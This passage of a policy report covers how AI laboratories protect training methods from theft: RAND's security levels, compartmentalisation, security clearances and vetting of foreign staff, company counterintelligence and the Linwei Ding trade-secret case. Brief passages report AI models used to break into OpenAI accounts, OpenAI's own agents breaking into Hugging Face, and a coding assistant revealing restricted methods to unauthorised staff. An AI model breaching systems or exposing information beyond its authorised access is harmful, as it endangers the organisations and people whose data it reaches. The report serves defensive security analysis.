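| Supply chain | Working through suppliers or borrowed code | 4 | 0 |

Five of the six additions involve someone watching, listening or talking, which is little use for stealing weights.

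The experts rated attacks through people, and through weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 might learn something from a former employee or find an exposed password. Such attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, so they need little skill. Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence at the top of their concerns.

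Not every human route is easy, though. Training an agent and getting them hired takes patience, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as costly. The rating concerns what attackers could do, not how often they do it.

A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a training method to an employee who has no permission to see it. The employee may not realise that the suggestion came from a restricted project.

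### The five levels

Each level matches a class of attacker, which RAND defines by the people, time and money available for one operation:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
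| ISL4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | Top state service on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders and crime syndicates share a level because defending against either costs about the same. Insiders have far less money but already have access. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

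ISL1 is ordinary good security practice. Staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password, the company watches its laptops and networks for intruders, and experimental models stay off the public internet. A researcher would barely notice any of this. But anyone who has logged in can still read about any method, so one stolen account could expose them all.

At ISL2, teams start to share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Managers enforce this habit without formal lists. The company also manages work phones and laptops, bans sensitive messages over personal email, trains staff to recognise spies, and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. Researchers have to ask for some things they used to look up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the burden small for the protection it provides.

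ISL3 formalises the habit. The company labels documents by sensitivity and divides its methods into compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the lists and records what passes between compartments. Researchers may not use their own devices, and printing, copying and screenshots are limited. They clear their desks and accept spot checks, background screening and software that looks for unusual behaviour. The constraints are noticeable, but defence contractors and other regulated firms already work under similar ones.

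At ISL4, work on the most sensitive methods moves to networks with no connection to the internet, in buildings without Wi-Fi, and researchers leave their phones outside. No one can open the most sensitive material alone. Staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews what they publish, searches them on the way out, and requires some of them to take holidays so that a stand-in can spot anything unusual. They may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company, although a laboratory that builds such assistants could presumably run its own inside the building.

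ISL5 restricts the most valuable methods to people with security clearances or an equivalent, under a single country's system. They work only in isolated, shielded buildings and may not discuss the work elsewhere, even in private. Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and staff might have to live on site. Security takes priority over keeping the work going, and the rules still apply when systems fail. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas they say the lower levels "can likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

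### Why dividing up knowledge is the central tool

Because a company cannot keep all its methods in one place, RAND's scheme relies on compartmentalisation, splitting information so that each person sees only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating model design from data processing, or current products from plans for future ones, but they expect each company to draw its own boundaries. A thief who gets into one compartment learns only part of what a rival would need.

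Other things being equal, a method is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of *n* people has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995^*n*. That is about 63% for 200 people, 26% for 60 and 14% for 30. The 0.5% is invented, and spies might focus more on each member of a smaller group. But vetting and training would have to make each of the 200 people nearly seven times less likely to leak to match the protection of cutting the group to 30.

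Compartmentalisation also explains why a given security level is more burdensome for methods than for weights. Most researchers can use a model through an interface without handling the weight file, so strict rules about the server that stores it affect few people. But researchers need to know about methods, and they work on them by talking, drawing on whiteboards and reading colleagues' code. To protect methods at the same level, a company has to regulate those activities for everyone involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a laboratory could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

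Splitting up knowledge among staff is particularly awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A method for cleaning data may work only with a certain model design, and someone has to know about both to discover this.

### One training trick at three levels

Suppose a laboratory finds that showing a model its training data in a particular order cuts the computing power needed for training by a fifth. Two hundred employees know about the method. Twelve invented it and understand why it works, 48 engineers use it in the main training run, 60 prepare the data, and the other 80 saw it in a company chat channel. These details are imaginary, but they follow RAND's rules and its example of a data specialist who needs to know about another team's method.

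At ISL2, the company moves the code and documents to a place that only the first 120 people can open. The other 80 still remember what they read, so the move protects little if the basic idea is the whole secret, and more if the value lies in exact settings or later improvements. When someone outside the group needs to know whether a new batch of text will suit the method, they ask their manager, who gets a summary from the team that runs it. The delay might be short, but the system depends on managers refusing requests for the full document when a summary would do.

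At ISL3, the trick gets a codeword and a list of the 60 people allowed to know it, who are its inventors and the engineers who use it. The 60 people who prepare the data lose access. Someone on the list writes them a summary of which kinds of text work best, without explaining the trick, and the company's software records the transfer. An attacker who took over every account on the data team would get the summary, along with whatever the team members remembered or had kept from before. A less visible drawback is that a data specialist who would have noticed a way to improve the trick no longer knows enough about it to have the idea.

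At ISL5, perhaps 30 people work on the trick, all in one isolated building. Some of its inventors may be excluded because they lack the right nationality or have joined another top-level compartment. The data team does not know who works there and sends its question to an administrator, who may handle the request but not the technical content. Two researchers prepare an answer, a security officer checks it, and two people together carry it out of the building on a storage device. RAND does not estimate how long this would take, but answering a question that once took a chat message now involves at least five people.

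Even then, 170 others remember the trick as it was before the rules changed. ISL5 would protect later improvements, but it could protect the original idea only if the company had applied ISL5 while few people knew the idea. Someone would therefore have to recognise a valuable method almost as soon as it was invented, when its value is hardest to judge.

### What the experts disputed and what RAND leaves open

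The experts largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain, on the need for compartments, and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical security. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded buildings and soundproof rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against foreign states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew best. Successful eavesdropping seldom becomes public, so a cybersecurity specialist could easily underestimate it. An intelligence officer's experience comes from targets such as embassies, which may be attacked more heavily than a software company.

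Measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture were highly controversial. Neither side denied that strict measures were expensive or that only strict measures would stop a determined state, but they disagreed about whether the training methods were worth protecting this way.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not settle that question, or rank the measures within a level. They leave the choice to each company, which has to consider how much harm a method could do, how soon others might discover it, and what competitors are doing. That is a sensible limit for a technical manual, but it means the scale is not evidence that training methods should be state secrets. Proposals for compulsory protection would still need someone, presumably an official, to choose the methods and the level.

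The highest levels are also hard to reach without government help. A company can buy shielding and biometric locks and write its own travel rules, but only the government can grant its staff security clearances. RAND's standard for buildings at ISL5 is the one American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold some of their most sensitive material. Meeting it requires specialised construction and a strict approval process that can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any company that might need ISL5 to approach the national security agencies early.

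Voluntary advice and shared intelligence could help a company reach ISL3, which covers criminals and most insiders. Aschenbrenner and Arnold want protection against hostile states, which roughly corresponds to ISL4 or ISL5. At those levels, staff would have to accept a very different working life.

### What laboratories reportedly do

Press reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that at least one leading laboratory had trouble with much more basic measures. In a Reuters report published by The Indian Express in November, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company stored most of its code in a single shared repository. It had also kept much of its research documentation on the workplace chat service Slack and the code-hosting service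 GitHub.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain all of its code, its weights or critical details of its models. One of the five people also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The complaint and OpenAI's reply may both be true. If the shared code revealed valuable methods, OpenAI fell short of ISL2 for those methods, even if it protected the rest, but the complaint matters much less if the code revealed only routine engineering. Outsiders cannot tell what the shared code revealed, partly because "critical details" could mean many things.

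The shared repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, since an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful. According to the same report, AI agents can now search that much material. In July, three researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts. The firm said they had reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. AI-assisted attacks are also a problem for RAND's scale, which measures attackers by people and money and rests on judgements from May 2025. If AI lets three people do what used to take ten, a laboratory at a given level will be less safe than the scale suggests.

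OpenAI has since put far more people into security. One unnamed source told Reuters that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on it. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explains that the company had underestimated its models' hacking ability until July, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first part of his plan is to use OpenAI's models to secure its code. This should help against the software attacks in RAND's catalogue, but finding bugs does not stop employees from revealing training methods in conversation.

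OpenAI addresses that risk through training. In October, shortly after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder, Mint carried a *Wall Street Journal* report on this. People familiar with the training said the company warns staff about strangers who befriend them at playgrounds, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce them. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are working for someone else. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such training belongs to ISL2, and the whiteboard rule resembles the clean desks of ISL3. But training doesn't reduce what each person knows, so it cannot replace compartments.

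Anthropic may have a similar weakness in its internal chat. In late October, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. OpenAI similarly said that the hacker in its 2023 breach had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but according to Reuters the hacker still took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Keeping such details out of company-wide channels is one of the cheapest steps on RAND's scale.

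Both companies have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them produce new ideas. Some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns with management concluded that it cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it invests heavily in security. But its recent security work has mostly taken engineers' time, and ISL3 and above would also restrict what researchers could read and whom they could talk to.

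## Security clearances and vetting for laboratory staff

RAND's top security level restricts a laboratory's most valuable methods to people with security clearances or an equivalent. Arnold wants clearances for everyone who works on high-risk models. A clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Normally only US citizens can get one, and only if an agency has a reason to sponsor them. Both conditions are a problem for AI companies, because they employ many foreign researchers and their secrets mostly belong to them, not the government.

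### How a clearance works

The basic rules come from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. An agency may clear a citizen after an investigation that shows loyalty, sound judgement and reliability. A cleared person may see a particular classified file only if they also need the information for their work.

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. Federal employees go through their agency. A private company first needs approval under the National Industrial Security Program, which governs contractors' access to classified information. A federal agency or an already approved contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires classified information. Officials then review who owns and runs the company, which could matter for a laboratory with foreign investors. Its most senior manager and its security officer also need clearances. The company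 can then put employees forward, but only as many as the classified work requires, and it may not build up a reserve of cleared staff for possible later use.

A laboratory cannot decide by itself to have its researchers cleared. A training method that a company develops with its own money is normally a trade secret, so there is no classified information for a clearance to give access to. A laboratory with a classified defence contract can get clearances for the people working on it, but this does not make the laboratory's own training methods classified. To clear everyone near the core methods, the government would have to classify the methods, bring the staff into another classified project, or get new authority to investigate people for access to private secrets. The White House's June memorandum takes a much milder step by offering to help willing companies vet their staff, and a company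 could act on the results without anyone holding a clearance.

The investigation starts with a long questionnaire about the applicant's addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators mostly check records for a Secret clearance, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines in a directive known as SEAD-4. Under the guideline on foreign influence, they consider whether another government could put pressure on the applicant through relatives or property abroad. An American citizen born in China can pass, but having parents in Beijing may well make the case slower and harder.

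The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most security clearance investigations. According to its figures for late 2024, the fastest 90% of new cases took an average of about eight months for Top Secret and between four and five months for Secret. It has since worked through part of its backlog, so waits may now be shorter, and some applicants can start earlier on an interim clearance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), on bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis, concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for that purpose. Delays would also matter to a laboratory, because some of its methods may give it an advantage for only a few weeks.

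Non-citizens are normally ineligible for clearances because the order requires citizenship. The government also finds it hard to investigate a life spent in another country, especially a hostile one. The order does let an agency with a compelling reason grant limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise, but only for a specific project and if investigators can properly check the person's past ten years. The person may see only information that the United States could release to their own country. Under the rules for contractors, limited access also stops at Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information. A British specialist might occasionally qualify, but a Chinese citizen almost never could, since the government would have to be willing to release the same information to China.

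Clearance rules are stricter than the export rules, which treat a permanent resident much like a citizen. They would have kept out the defendants in the two best-known recent cases: Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and permanent resident charged over the recorder at OpenAI. But clearances do not stop every insider. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted military secrets in an online chat group a decade later, both held Top Secret clearances.

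### How many researchers are foreign nationals

No leading American laboratory publishes the nationalities of its researchers. Estimates rely on proxies, which people often repeat as if they were counts of nationality.

The most commonly quoted figure for the Chinese share of AI researchers in the United States comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and treats the country where they studied as undergraduates as their country of origin. Among the top fifth of researchers working in the United States, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Chinese share was 27% in the 2019 version. *China is winning the AI talent race*,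 an Economist article, found a share of roughly 35% among authors at American institutions at the 2025 conference. The samples differ somewhat, but about a third is a fair summary of recent years.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Washington think tank aligned with President Trump, has made much larger claims. Its *Under the Radar* (July 2026) said AFPI's research had shown that over half of researchers at top AI companies were foreign nationals. It added that perhaps as many as 50% of all the companies' researchers were "unvetted Chinese nationals". It gave no data for either figure.

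AFPI had given a lower estimate three months earlier. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at AFPI, told a House committee that about 38% of top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions had earned their first degrees in China, and that the vast majority of these were probably Chinese nationals. He made the same inference in a policy brief dated the same day, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), and cited MacroPolo's 2022 figure both times.

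MacroPolo's figure of 38% differs from the claim of "perhaps 50%" at the leading companies in three ways. First, MacroPolo's figure is based on where researchers took their first degrees, not on their nationality. Some people with Chinese first degrees have become American citizens, and some Chinese nationals took their first degrees in the United States, so the figure could be too high or too low. Second, it covers conference authors rather than laboratory staff. MacroPolo (2020) noted that its first sample of researchers at American institutions included graduate students, while companies that keep their best methods secret probably publish less and so are underrepresented. Third, the increase from 38% to "perhaps 50%" has no stated basis.

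The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, people with Chinese first degrees made up about 60% of those without American ones (38 out of 63). If the same proportion held among foreign nationals, a laboratory where half the researchers were Chinese nationals would be about 83% foreign. That is possible in one team. Seven of the first eleven hires at Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China, according to *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, an opinion piece in Splice Today. But so high a share seems unlikely across the leading companies as a whole, given that more than a third of MacroPolo's sample had American first degrees.

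AFPI's other claim, that over half are foreign nationals, is more plausible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, July 2026) cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. If more than about 29% of the group were citizens, foreign nationals would be a minority of leading researchers, but nobody has published that percentage. Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, so a large foreign share among newer recruits would not be surprising.

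### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers admits only cleared citizens to its core methods. The number it would shut out depends on whose figures are right. The first row of the table uses AFPI's figure, taking "over half" to mean 55%. The second uses MacroPolo's 2022 shares and counts everyone without an American first degree as a foreign national. The third assumes that one in three of those people has since become a citizen, which is a guess.

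| Assumption | Chinese nationals | Other foreign nationals | US citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFPI's figures | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| MacroPolo's shares, none naturalised | 380 | 250 | 370 |
| MacroPolo's shares, a third naturalised | about 253 | about 167 | about 580 |

The laboratory would exclude between 420 and 630 of its researchers, more than two in five even at the low end, on the day the rule took effect. Based on MacroPolo's shares, about 40% of those excluded would come from countries other than China, including close allies. If one citizen in ten then refused to apply or failed the investigation, between 333 and 522 people could eventually work on the core methods, and many of them would first have to wait months for a clearance decision.

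A citizenship rule would have a similar effect on a single method. If the 200 people who know a valuable training method have the same mix of nationalities, between 84 and 126 of them would lose access. This would bring some benefit, because a smaller group is easier to protect. But a company could also shrink the group by limiting access to people who need the method, which would let it keep the inventors, whereas a citizenship rule might remove them and leave people who only use the method.

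### The case for exclusion

Mahmood's argument for exclusion is that the Chinese government can pressure its researchers abroad, and it does not assume that most of them are disloyal. He points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires any citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work, and says that Chinese spies are known to pressure nationals doing research abroad. A researcher who has done nothing wrong could receive a threat against a relative next year, which no background check today could detect.

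In a letter reported by The Washington Times (2026), Senator Tom Cotton and ten other senators asked the Department of Energy to bar Chinese nationals from its national laboratories. They wrote that vetting could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence screeners and would not reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members. They also argued that Beijing could compel even scientists with no link to the government to hand over what they had learned. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that administration officials also considered barring private companies' foreign employees from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the president's June executive order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models.

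The argument that China could pressure staff through their relatives is reasonable for people with close family there. A clearance rule would normally also exclude Canadians and Indians, for whom the argument is weaker. It might still admit an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, although the argument applies to that person too. Nationality is a rough guide to the risk, though a company can check it in minutes.

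### Vetting without exclusion by nationality

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to judge people by their access, contacts and conduct. They would build on technology control plans, the written procedures that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to decide which foreign employees may see export-controlled technology. Such a plan covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. A laboratory would also have to record employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that isn't stored in any file.

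The depth of vetting would depend on how much damage a person could do:

- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face scrutiny modelled on SEAD-4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring.

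Khawam and Schnabel borrow the middle step from American arms export rules, which in some cases let a company share military technology with a foreign employee after screening for "substantive contacts" of this kind, rather than deciding by nationality alone.

These tiers are based on access to models and would fit training methods less well. Only a few employees can move a weight file, so a company can investigate them closely at modest cost, but hundreds may know a valuable training method. Putting all of them in the top tier would be close to running a private clearance system, while putting them in the middle tier would mean relying mainly on their answers about travel and contacts.

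State employment law, which Toner named as an obstacle to close vetting, would affect this approach too. Khawam and Schnabel cite California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which requires an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone to tell that person what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation about access. They also propose that Congress override the state rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

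Under that arrangement, a researcher whom the government advised against hiring might never learn why or have a chance to correct a mistake. Applicants for security clearances can normally see the reasons for a refusal, as far as security allows, and appeal. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose an equivalent process.

Khawam and Schnabel's approach would also exclude some people. A Chinese national would still need an export licence for a job involving controlled technology, and each application covers one person. The policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive information covered by the arms export rules. Khawam and Schnabel accept that laboratories may have to keep some employees away from work meant to draw weapons-related answers out of a model. They think this would affect few jobs, which is probably right under present rules but would change if the government controlled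 the training methods themselves.

### Where excluded researchers go

The main objection to excluding people is that they will take their skills to a rival. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on secret American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over alleged membership of the Communist Party, which he denied. When he tried to go back to China, officials detained him and kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

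His case shows how bad the outcome can be, but it is a single, extreme case. China also had Soviet help with missiles in the late 1950s, so it is hard to say how much time he saved China. An AI researcher would be much harder to keep in the country today, and might leave with knowledge that is only weeks old.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, is a more recent example, of scrutiny rather than exclusion. Serious cases in that period included the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited people inside aviation companies. But prosecutors also charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Many of those cases concerned Chinese links left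 off forms, with no allegation of stolen secrets. The department ended the programme after criticism that it treated Chinese heritage as suspicious. David Cattler, who led the clearance agency until September 2025, warned C4ISRNET of the same kind of error in automated vetting, saying that the tools can find patterns in large datasets but human analysts have to judge context and intent.

In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt the government had racially profiled them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites this finding along with visa delays and phone searches at the border. Studies of other disciplines found a sharp rise in departures to China over the same years.

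Sheehan and Zhuang then checked whether the same had happened in AI. They followed 100 researchers who had Chinese undergraduate degrees, had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Suspicion and visa trouble had evidently not driven most of them out. Those who left were unusually influential. Five became professors at top Chinese universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, one of three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its models.

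These numbers give sceptics of exclusion little direct support, because none of the 100 had lost access to their work through a general ban. A ban would be a much stronger reason to leave than an unpleasant climate, though some researchers would still stay by moving to a university, a less sensitive project or a company outside the rule. If the Chinese nationals in the imaginary laboratory left for China at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 25 to 50 would go over six years without exclusion. If exclusion doubled the rate, another 25 to 50 would go, and each might have worked on the core methods. A supporter of exclusion would need to think that it prevents more damage from future spies than the extra departures would cause, and neither amount is known.

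The effect on recruitment may be larger and is easier to see in the data. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports, from The Economist's figures, that nearly 70% of NeurIPS researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China in 2025, more than double the 2019 share. Khawam and Schnabel cite a figure that 72% of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions, which is very hard to reconcile with The Economist's count, but their argument does not need it. Sheehan and Zhuang also report that more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay at home. Better opportunities in China explain some of this, so American suspicion is not the only cause, but a citizenship rule at the leading companies would give students one more reason not to come.

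### What laboratories do themselves

AI companies have so far mostly tried to watch their staff more closely and make them harder to fool. According to Mint, OpenAI's training on approaches by spies includes a story about an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned away a woman who came to his hotel room with champagne, the spies sent another woman, and then a young man. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that real approaches seldom begin with a request for secrets. He lists subtler signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or a new friend who wants to meet influential colleagues.

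The companies are also hiring people who used to do this work for the government. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
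| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI more than doubled in a year, although both companies were already growing quickly, and the figures do not cover what the new staff do or how many stayed. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. If so, some of these hires may leave the government with fewer people to run the investigations a clearance scheme would need.

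Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Of these measures, Meta's rule comes closest to restricting access to methods by need, and it does not refer to nationality.

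Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more of them. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Good identity checks should catch many of the false applicants. A former intelligence officer on the payroll can look for signs of pressure on employees, the problem Mahmood raises, but has no right to consult the government's files. In December 2026 Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, told the Financial Times that the companies would need classified threat assessments from the government to defend against a state such as China. She said stronger protection would also mean limiting what employees can access (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other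 government hackers*).

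## Prosecuting the theft of AI trade secrets

If a company's vetting and monitoring fail to prevent a theft, it can still go to the police or to court. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences for stealing trade secrets, ordinary theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) and economic espionage (§ 1831). Prosecutors used both against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, but by the end of August 2026 only his convictions for ordinary theft still stood.

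### What each crime requires

Under either statute, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, received or passed it on without permission. The statutes differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended or known.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | An economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, or to a body or agent of one; knowing that it would benefit is enough |
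| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended or knew it | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Maximum for one person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

The Act treats a company as an arm of a foreign government only if that government substantially owns, controls or directs it. An engineer who took a training method to a Chinese AI company that the state does not own would therefore normally face the lesser charge, unless prosecutors could prove that he intended or knew that the theft would help the state. This limits the use of § 1831 in the cases that most worry supporters of secrecy.

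A trade secret need not be written down, so a researcher who memorises a method and describes it to a rival can be guilty, but this is much harder to prove than copying a file. Suppose that one of the 200 people who know the imaginary trick for ordering training data joins another company, which starts using the same trick six months later. He learned it lawfully, so the crime would have to be telling someone, probably in a conversation that nobody recorded. His new employer could say that its own staff came up with the trick or that it came from one of the other 199, and he could say that he brought only his general skill. A copied file would rule out most of these arguments, because it would contain the secret and his old employer's logs would show who copied it and when.

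Poor security inside a laboratory also weakens a prosecution, since the defence can argue that the company never took reasonable measures to protect the secret. It would be difficult to prosecute the theft of a method that 80 uninvolved employees could read in a chat channel.

### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

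The indictment sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, and the software that manages them. Two cover its machines built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the more common kind of AI chip, and two cover a custom network card. All seven concern how to build the supercomputers on which companies train models. The software that spreads work over thousands of chips comes closest to a training method because it makes training cheaper. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a recipe for a model.

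Published figures for the amount Ding took vary from 500 files to 14,000 pages. The first indictment, in 2024, put it at more than 500 files, a figure news reports still repeat. The 2025 indictment raised it to more than 1,000. After the trial the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, mentions only "more than two thousand pages", apparently because it counts the pages that contained trade secrets and leaves out other confidential material. If so, about a seventh of the pages Ding copied were at issue in the trial.

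While he was copying files, Ding was also looking for work in China. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China from that October and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. One Zhisuan document said the company knew Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. The indictment does not allege that he passed the files to anyone, although some press accounts say he gave the material to China.

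Google logged file transfers, looked for suspicious activity and limited these secrets to staff who needed them, but Ding was one of those staff. The company first noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was abroad. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

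### Why the espionage convictions failed

A grand jury charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 it replaced them with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused because § 1831 does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. He thought the evidence that Ding wanted state-linked customers was enough for those counts to go ahead. But according to PYMNTS, he already found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China itself rather than to profit from an opportunity that China offered.

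On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In June, Judge Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*. On 20 August, he upheld the seven theft convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

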